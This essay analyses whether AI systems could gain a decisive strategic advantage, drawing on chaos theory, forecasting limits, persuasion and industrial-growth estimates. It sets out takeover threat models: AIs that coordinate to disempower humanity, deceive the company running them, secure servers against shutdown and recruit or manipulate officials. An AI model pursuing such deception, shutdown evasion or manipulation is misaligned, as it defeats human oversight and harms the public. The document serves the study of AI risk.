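# Does decisive strategic advantage depend on predictable aggregates or on unpredictable particulars?

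## What decisive strategic advantage means and when averages are predictable

A decisive strategic advantage is a large enough lead in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Writers on AI risk now use it when they ask whether an AI system, or a company or government that controls one, could overpower everyone else.

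Part of the answer depends on how much such an actor would have to predict. It would need to predict some aggregates, which are totals or averages over many people, machines or events, such as factory output, the number of working drones, or the share of a population that accepts the new order. It may also need to predict particulars, which are single events or decisions whose own outcome matters, such as whether a minister signs an order. An insurer can estimate quite closely how many of its customers will crash their cars next year but has almost no idea which ones. An actor that could likewise predict aggregates but not particulars could plan an arms build-up with some confidence and still be unable to predict what the minister will do.

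### Domination and the singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) had already described the condition that a successful dominator would bring about. He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. Bostrom counted a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another as possible singletons. A decisive lead in AI could produce a singleton because the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up, above all in technologies that affect its security.

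The power to prevent threats is a demanding condition because Bostrom allowed no exceptions. An agency that foils ninety-nine conspiracies but falls to the hundredth never met it. For a similar reason, the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since a dominator may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. The advantage also depends on the actor's situation. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

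Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, found Bostrom's definition too broad for judging particular routes to power and proposed a narrower one. Under it, an actor has the advantage if it can unilaterally stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Bostrom separated having an advantage from being willing to use it, but Pimpale's definition requires both, so a pathogen that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might give the advantage to a terrorist group but could not give it to a democracy. The definition also reduces the goal from dictating the future to stopping a technological race, which an enforceable treaty might achieve without a war.

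Even the narrower goal mixes aggregates with particulars. Pimpale argues that the advantage must defeat nuclear deterrence by removing a victim's ability to strike back, its leaders' will to do so, or the harm that retaliation would cause. Retaliation depends on both an aggregate, the number of missiles that survive a first strike, and a particular, whether a surviving leader orders their launch. The aggregate leaves little room for error, since a few surviving missiles may be enough to deter an attack.

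### Forecasting, controlling and winning more often

An actor whose plan depends on a particular event does not always need to predict it. Suppose the plan requires one minister's signature. The actor might need to forecast the minister's decision if, for instance, it must commit money months beforehand. It might instead control the decision by bribing or replacing the minister, or avoid it by finding a legal route that needs no signature. If the actor is seeking signatures from a hundred ministers in a hundred countries, it only needs to succeed more often than its rivals do.

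In ordinary life, people often have one of these abilities without the others. Astronomers can forecast eclipses but cannot control them. A jailer controls where prisoners sleep without being able to predict where they would otherwise go, and a driver stays on the road by feedback control, correcting the steering as the bends appear. A casino can neither forecast nor control the spin of a roulette wheel, but it makes money because the odds slightly favour it and it runs a great many spins. A player with a 51 per cent chance of winning each of a series of independent, equal-stake contests has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after ten thousand. The same edge gives almost no advantage in a one-shot step, which nobody can retry after failure.

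So a proof that an event is unforeseeable would weaken a plan that requires forecasting it. The proof alone would not weaken a plan that requires control, and it may be irrelevant to a plan that requires a small edge over many attempts.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos is one reason a particular can be unpredictable. A chaotic system is deterministic, so its present state fixes its entire future, but two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially fast. An initial error δ grows to roughly δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which errors grow. Chaos has no agreed exact definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), though the usual descriptions also include nonlinearity (doubling a cause need not double its effect) and motion that never repeats. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz brought chaos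 to wide attention in 1963 with a small model of convection.

If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful until δe^(λT) reaches Δ. Solving for T gives the length of time available:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, T depends mostly on λ and only very weakly on the initial error and the tolerance, as Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues observe in *Predictability*. Suppose that errors double every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day, and that the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Each tenfold improvement in the instruments adds 3.3 days, so a thirty-day forecast requires instruments a million times better.

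When Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T becomes the prediction horizon, the time after which a detailed forecast is no better than a base rate (how often the event happens anyway). Werndl (2009) argued in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* that chaos is distinctive because sufficiently distant past events make practically no difference to the probability of any event being predicted. The base rates remain predictable. In one version of the logistic map, a one-line equation that generates chaotic sequences, almost every starting value on the system's attractor leads to the same long-run distribution of values. We may therefore be able to predict the histogram of the next thousand steps without being able to predict each step.

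The formula is inexact for real systems because errors of different sizes grow at different rates. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* replaces the constant λ with a rate that usually falls as the error gets larger, which gives a longer horizon than the simple formula. This pattern also limits how much time very precise instruments can gain, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

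Weather is the best-studied case. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on forecasts to work from 1966 that estimated that errors double every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend skill in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days. Their own experiment challenges the limit. Using past weather from 2020, they adjusted the initial state given to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs some skill lasted 33 days. But the method requires the future weather as an input, and the same initial states improved a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent. Better starting points evidently exist, but it is unclear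 whether anyone could find them in time to issue a forecast.

### Irreducible processes and coarse descriptions

Computational irreducibility would limit prediction even with perfect measurement. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to simulate or observe it (*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, 1985). Bacterial growth, by contrast, has a shortcut. A program that adds new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to cover n generations, while one that doubles the total needs only n steps (Tabatabaei Ghomi, *Setting the Demons Loose*, 2022). Wolfram's main examples of irreducibility are cellular automata, rows of cells that turn black or white at each step according to the colours of their neighbours. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. In *Can AI Solve Science?*,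 Wolfram argues that AI cannot jump ahead of an irreducible process either. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out only prediction to the highest standard, such as infinite precision or a single method for every case. Approximate forecasts of particular cases may still be possible, and Wolfram too accepts that irreducible systems always have some aspects that are easy to compute.

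Coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few averaged variables instead of all its details, is the main way to find those aspects. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, use the example of the air in an office. It contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and nobody can track one past a few collisions, yet pressure, volume and temperature follow the simple law pV = nRT. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain the 256 simplest cellular automata. One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and marked a group black only if all three cells were black. The groups then followed rule 128, which quickly settles into a steady state, so a simple rule gave exact answers about a complicated one. They succeeded in coarse-graining 240 of the 256 rules.

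*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from this line of work that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. That claim goes further than the experiments. Every attempt to find a coarse description failed for sixteen rules, and the fully predictable version of rule 110 that Israeli and Goldenfeld found goes entirely blank after a single step. A more important limit is that a coarse description is only useful for coarse questions, so knowing what happens to the large black patches is little help to somebody who needs the colour of one particular cell.

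However, the gain can be large when the coarse question is the right one. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the accuracy of AI weather models to training data that omit fast, small-scale motion. They compared two versions of Pangu-Weather and found that the version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps stayed skilful for 2.0. They also trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, had an error growth rate about one-eighth that of a network trained on the full data. In the horizon formula, better instruments reduce δ, which is inside the logarithm, so the horizon grows only logarithmically. A well-chosen average reduces λ, and cutting λ by a factor of eight makes the horizon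 eight times longer, all else equal.

### When averages are predictable

Air pressure is steady because it comes from a vast number of collisions, each of which has little effect. Averages of human behavior can be steady for the same reason, but people read the same news, work in the same economy and copy one another, so their choices can move together. The more closely they do, the less steady the average is.

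Take n quantities, each with standard deviation σ, and let every pair of them have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the part with n in it shrinks towards zero and the part with ρ alone stays where it is.

If a million people each make an independent yes-or-no choice at even odds, σ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the share who say yes is 0.5/√1,000,000, or 0.0005. The result will almost always fall within about a tenth of a percentage point of 50 per cent. If ρ is 0.01 instead, the standard deviation is about 0.05, a hundred times larger, and results of 42 or 57 per cent are unremarkable. The share is then no easier to predict than it would be for a hundred independent people, and increasing the million to a billion would not help. A correlation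 of 0.01 arises when a shared influence typically shifts everyone's chance of saying yes by five percentage points in the same direction.

A forecaster who learns about the shared influence, from yesterday's news or a good poll, can allow for it, and the remaining individual differences average out. Aggregates are therefore predictable when they consist of many small contributions whose common causes are either weak or visible in advance. These conditions do not always last. Sornette and Osorio describe "dragon-kings", extreme events that arise when positive feedback temporarily takes hold, and they count financial crashes among the likely cases. An average measured in calm years is a poor guide to such a period, although Sornette and Osorio think the build-up may give warning.

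Averaging also fails when a single contribution carries too much weight. Suppose one ruler's vote counts for half of a decision and a million independent citizens share the other half. The standard deviation rises from 0.0005 to 0.25, and adding citizens does not reduce it. The ruler's choice is a pivotal particular, meaning that a large outcome depends on it and other events do not average it away. A garrison commander's choice during a coup can be another. A very close vote creates the same difficulty without a ruler, because a forecaster can predict the vote share to within a tenth of a percentage point and still be unable to name the winner.

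It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether aggregates or particulars decided an outcome. In the discussion of Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of decisive strategic advantage. The participant argued that a few hundred men with superior technology had beaten a large empire, and that this was no fluke because it happened twice. Another replied that the Spaniards had won by killing or capturing the opposing leaders and by unknowingly spreading diseases. A third pointed to the many local allies who joined them. These are informal remarks, not historical research, but they show the difficulty, because they credit both aggregates (weapons, epidemics and allies) and a particular (the capture of a ruler). If the captures were decisive and both expeditions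 managed them, then superior force let the attackers control a pivotal particular without needing a long-range forecast.

Three views of decisive strategic advantage differ over how often such particulars arise and what a capable actor can do about them. The first, which the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have defended, is that unpredictable particulars make long-range strategy ineffective, so even a far more intelligent planner gains little from looking far ahead. The second is that a side with enough superiority in numbers, production and technology wins however the particulars turn out. The third is that good plans need little prediction, because a planner can choose steps that work in most plausible futures and correct them along the way.

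## The view that chaos limits strategic planning

Barak and Edelman concede more than most sceptics of AI takeover in their November 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They start by assuming that someone will build a machine that far outperforms everyone alive today in many fields, and that it may make long-term plans. But they doubt that it could out-plan people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

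The essay distinguishes short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal ends in a product that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. World domination is a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman suppose that it might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

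They then imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They argue that if the all-AI firm could not crush its rival, an AI trying to take over the world should not expect to crush a humanity that has AI tools.

### From forecasting to strategy

Barak and Edelman's argument begins with forecasting. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one a few days ahead, but this advantage disappears by the prediction horizon, where a rule of thumb such as the seasonal average does just as well. They think economic forecasts behave in much the same way. They also cite the researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that no amount of effort can answer.

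The argument uses the word "chaotic" loosely. A footnote explains that the systems need not meet every formal requirement for chaos, although sensitivity to starting conditions is crucial. The horizon formula can't be used to calculate how many months or years ahead a war or an election can be forecast, because nobody knows how fast the errors grow. The premise is also compatible with good long-range forecasts of aggregates, such as the seasonal average. But an AI's opponents can look up the seasonal average too, so it gives the AI no advantage.

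The next premise is that extra intelligence helps less in long-range strategy than in engineering. Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether market share then rose. The chief executive's plans would be more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The firm would have to follow such a plan blindly and would benefit only if it continued to the end. Barak and Edelman argue that real life contains too many surprises for such plans to be very useful. They concede that an AI might have superhuman intuition about business, but they saw no evidence for it in the deep learning of 2022.

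Their last premise is that people can obtain most of AI's benefits from systems with short-term goals. Engineers might extract useful modules from a long-term AI and leave its goals behind. People might also be able to check plans they could not have devised, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. Short-term AI could also strengthen defences directly, for instance by helping programmers prove that important software is secure against hackers.

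### The Swedish test scores

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use the Swedish army's cognitive tests of recruits. They take the figures, which cover only men, from Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
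| Political scientists | +0.9 | 513 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman classify the politicians and company heads as long-range decision-makers. These men scored lower than the professionals but earned more. If rapid information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies are making a mistake by not hiring cleverer chief executives, given how much companies pay for the role.

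The three-standard-deviation test is too demanding. Doctors also fail it, averaging only +1.2, yet hardly anyone would conclude that intelligence is unimportant in medicine. The averages for company heads are also evidence against the view, since they rise from +0.4 in the smallest firms to +0.85 in the largest, even though running a large firm involves more people and probably longer plans.

The gap in test scores between doctors and mayors has other possible explanations. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, suggests that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and that selecting for these could mean accepting lower test scores. Medical schools also select students largely on academic results, while voters don't choose mayors that way. The averages reflect who gets each job, but the premise is about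 who does it well. A better test would compare the records of high-scoring and low-scoring mayors.

One commenter on the essay disputed the classification, arguing that scientists can pursue very long programmes while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter. The commenter's example was Richard Hamilton, whose approach Grigori Perelman eventually turned into a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Even if the classification is right, all nine groups lie within one standard deviation of one another, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about a machine that might think thousands of times faster than the Swedish recruits in the data.

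### How soon a pinball becomes unpredictable

Physics provides firmer evidence of a limit. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) looked for tasks that even a mind with unlimited computing power would perform badly. People already play noughts and crosses about as well as possible because it is so easy. They may also be close to the best possible performance at some tasks that are too hard for any mind to do well. Chess is between these extremes, and machines have had plenty of room to surpass us at it.

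Pinball is Heninger and Johnson's example of a task that is too hard. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, simplifies the table to a level, frictionless surface with three round disks of radius R, each a distance L from the others. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them. Suppose that the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and bounces off at the same angle on the other side. A small error db in the ball's path changes the angle of impact by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce turns this into a difference of 2dθ in the ball's direction, and by the time the ball reaches the next disk the error has grown to at least

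2L dθ ≥ (2L/R) db

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Over twelve bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls start an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other misses it.

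In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, so a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Improving the precision a millionfold, to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more. Heninger treats an atom's width as the limit that quantum mechanics imposes, which is too strict for an object as heavy as a steel ball. In theory, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But this increases the maximum only from about 12 bounces to about 22, so the conclusion still holds.

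Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They earn most of their points from parts of the table where the ball behaves predictably. So the calculated limit on predicting the ball's path among the disks does not limit total scores in the same way. A political strategist might likewise avoid depending on an erratic minister by working through a reliable one, but the mathematics does not establish how often such a route exists.

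### Brains and persuasion

It is harder to say whether people are unpredictable in the way that pinballs are. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on nerve cells and brains, and finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at almost every scale. The retina, for example, goes from orderly to chaotic as a light flashes faster. Below nine flashes a second, it responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the pattern repeats only every second flash, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the response is chaotic.

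The evidence for whole brains is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings of normal electrical activity show chaos or only noise, although recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some brain activity is unpredictable beyond about a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain would soon diverge from the original.

However, the person's decisions may still be predictable more than a second ahead. An official who firmly opposes a coup will probably still oppose it in an hour, whatever her individual neurons do. Heninger and Johnson accept that much behaviour is predictable in this way. They note that if activity at some intermediate scale is not chaotic, it averages out the chaos at smaller scales, just as pressure averages out the collisions of molecules. A difference of one neuron seems most likely to matter when someone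 is almost evenly torn between two options. The officials whose choices decide a coup may be torn in this way, which would make their choices harder for a plotter to predict.

Some writers worry that a superintelligence could manipulate a person by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the copy and sending the one that worked. AI Impacts argues that this would be impossible if chaos ruled out accurate brain emulation. The best available models of people might then be rules of thumb like those we already use, and the limit on persuasion might be fairly low. Heninger and Johnson proposed testing this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not done so.

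However, a manipulator might not need an exact copy of a person. If an imperfect simulation is run a thousand times, and the simulated person accepts message A in 600 runs and message B in 400, the manipulator can send message A without knowing what the real person will do. This advantage is much less reliable for someone who must persuade a particular general on a given night than for someone who needs to persuade many people.

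Even this method requires stable statistics, and Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos that lack them. In non-stationary chaos, the probabilities themselves change unpredictably. A simulated person who accepts a message 60 per cent of the time today might accept it 20 per cent next week, and no one could calculate the change in advance. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts.

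In ordinary chaos, such as pinball, the base rates stay predictable, so a plan that relies on averages may be unaffected. If the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, the averages are unreliable too, which is a bigger problem for a would-be dominator. Heninger and Johnson point out that some patterns may remain even then, as they do in turbulent fluids, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They cite experiments that show non-stationary and multistable behaviour in nerve cells. It is much less clear whether whole societies behave like this, and *Chaos in Humans* says little about it beyond traffic, where flows can be chaotic, and financial markets, where chaos is hard to distinguish from noise.

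### Whether the argument proves too much

Human beings plan in the same chaotic world, and some of their long-range plans succeed. The campaign to eradicate smallpox lasted more than a decade, through wars and changes of government, and achieved its goal. If long-range plans fail because they require predictions that nobody can make, this one should have failed too. People evidently find enough regularity to achieve some very ambitious goals. To show that an AI could not achieve much more, a sceptic would also have to argue that people have already found nearly all the regularity worth finding. That is hard to believe, because people are still making discoveries, and Barak and Edelman themselves credit the scientific revolution with increasing economic output about 10,000-fold.

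This objection refutes the claim that long-range plans cannot work. It is weaker against Barak and Edelman's claim that additional intelligence brings diminishing returns, because people could be good at long-range planning and a superintelligence only slightly better.

AI Impacts accepts that the difference in skill may be smaller than one might expect, but denies that anyone has shown it to be close to zero. Heninger and Johnson think it unlikely that people with narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. They also correct the first premise: finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can be very difficult, so the best long-range strategist may still need great skill. But each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit as the planning horizon lengthens.

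They also make the large concession that a chaotic system need not remain chaotic. Traffic engineers design roads to prevent chaotic flows, and a planner may be able to remove the chaos from other systems, make it irrelevant or choose which pattern it follows. Brains are harder to control than roads, because complete control of a brain would require corrections more than once a second, some of them microscopic and inside the skull. But a dictator who can dismiss or imprison people does not need that kind of control.

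Heninger and Johnson were responding to a more fanciful story, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with lethal nanofactories. They argue that chaos theory rules out such a plan because some link in the chain will be unpredictable. They add that few people's views depend on the story, and that they had heard it but never seen it in writing. A plan with fewer links, or one that can be corrected along the way, is much less vulnerable to this problem.

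### Forecasting and persuasion near the human limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without relying on chaos theory. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They think trained people are already close to this limit in two areas that matter to anyone seeking power: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at either task.

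They think chess gives the wrong impression of AI's prospects because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which most real tasks do not require. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build specialised tools and keep control of the overall system. They also criticise the evidence for dangerous persuasion. In one set of tests, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Success in those tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk somebody into doing something ruinous.

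Forecasting scores can directly test the first of these predictions. Even if it is correct, an AI that only equals the best human forecasters could answer thousands of questions a day, while a human team might manage a few. The prediction about persuasion does not cover appeals to self-interest, such as a conspirator offering a colonel money or promotion. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics, so their argument gives little reassurance about routes to domination that depend mainly on force.

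### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. They expected it to struggle with long tasks because the training signal may shrink exponentially with the task's length. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about one attempt in 150 gets through 500 steps without reaching one, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from.

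This part of the essay is out of date. Reinforcement learning has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the best model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. Such estimates are rough, and the successor's 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the task length doubled almost twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and measurement error could hardly produce a trend that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,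 Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that public models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A task that takes a person 12 hours can still be short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because somebody can check the finished program without waiting years. The models did much worse on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

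Chaos is an unlikely cause of these failures, so they do little to support the 2022 essay. METR's researchers design useful evaluations, so the task is possible. The models more probably fail because reinforcement learning works badly when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Better training methods might solve that problem, but no training method would let a model predict the fortieth bounce of a pinball, because the ball's motion is chaotic.

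Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They now describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the main limit is how fast people and organisations can change. That would slow a company that needs customers and regulators to accept its products, but it might be less of an obstacle to an actor prepared to use force.

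Barak and Edelman also expected self-improvement to run into hard limits if AI progress depended mostly on computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that those limits are close. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

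Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, acknowledged the trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. Barak described continuing exponential improvement and a possible further acceleration as AI begins to speed up its own development. Barak also wrote that models were becoming better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Barak's optimism about survival had already taken a stronger form in *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025). One of its theses is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, although Barak warns in the introduction that the post omits hedges for readability.

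Faster AI research is consistent with the claim that chaos limits strategy, since Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at research, among other fields. But it could undermine their comparison between the two firms, which assumes that both have similar AI engineers. If research by AI speeds up further research, a small lead could grow until one firm has far better engineers than the other. The human chief executive might then lose despite being as good a strategist as the AI.

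## The view that growth, numbers and production are enough

A side that cannot out-plan its rivals might still outnumber and outproduce them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than capable people could defeat humanity if they all wanted to disempower it and coordinated to do so. In Karnofsky's view, the outcome would depend on how many AIs there were and what resources they had, compared with humans.

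AI systems could be numerous because training one takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions. But if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would be only a few million at first.

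One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post about chaos imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, with trillions of remote-controlled robot bodies. The commenter accepted that this AI would not be omniscient. It might be no better than we are at predicting a pinball's fortieth bounce, but it would do about 125,000 times as much thinking as everyone alive today.

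Such an AI is a long way off. The researcher Damon Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) that a server drawing about 12 kilowatts does the work of roughly 30 human brains, though this could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. At that efficiency, the commenter's AI would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts for its thinking alone, twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Karnofsky's smaller population has a more immediate problem, because people could switch off its servers. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", a property where nobody could shut them down. Karnofsky suggests they might recruit people to rent it, deceive the company that runs them about what its servers are doing, or make a deal with a government.

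This part of the plan depends on particulars. The AIs could approach thousands of people and would need only a few to agree, but one person who reported the offer might alert everyone else. If each approach had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the plan, a thousand approaches would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. In revolutions, too, people often start fighting soon after they see a chance of success.

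### An economy that builds its own workers

To win by production, the AIs or their owners would also need machines that can do physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how robot factories might build more robot factories. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps increasing physical output tenfold through better instructions, better-run firms and an influx of former office staff. Robots would then replace the workers, and very small machines might eventually replace the robots.

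Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper misprints both figures as billions). Factories that made only more factories would therefore take about two years to reproduce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this time to a year or less because they expect AI management to make factories more productive.

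They think that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, as they do for fruit flies and rats. The comparison shows that some complex things can reproduce this fast, but these doublings would also require building chip plants. The estimate of one year deserves much more confidence because it is based on real factories.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. US government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers and that every industry reinvests its output, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can expand together. With American production methods from 2017, output doubles roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it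 stays under two years. An economy that consumed half its output would double every 20 months. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes more efficient methods and puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

The result is surprising because today's rich economies take decades to double. Binder argues that they grow slowly because there is little point in building more factories without people to staff them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. A robot removes this limit. If it costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks.

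These are estimates of what an economy could do after AI had learned to do everything workers do. Binder says current systems are not close to this. Even after they reached it, total output would take several years to double, because the economy would start with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation alone would take about four years to double.

The person who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the EA Forum objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Few engineers have checked such claims in detail. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, could think of only one public attempt to design technology for a world with abundant AI labour, Binder's own work on solar power. People who follow the field closely also disagree about the starting point.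 In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI that could sustain itself without any people is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

### The arithmetic of outgrowing

Suppose that one country produces 25 per cent of world output. Its output is one-third of everyone else's. At 90 per cent, its output would be nine times everyone else's, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of 27. If the leader grows continuously at a rate g and everyone else at a rate r, this takes

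T = ln 27/(g − r)

The United States produces about a quarter of world output today. The table shows how long a country starting from that share would take to reach three different shares if the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent a year.

| Leader's growth | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling every six years | 13 | 39 | 67 |
| 30 per cent a year | 4 | 12 | 21 |
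| One doubling a year | 1.7 | 5 | 9 |

The first row uses the actual growth of the world's stock of robots, which most recently took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Investment in AI has grown much faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that spending on AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. But the table is about the goods an economy produces, not investment in AI.

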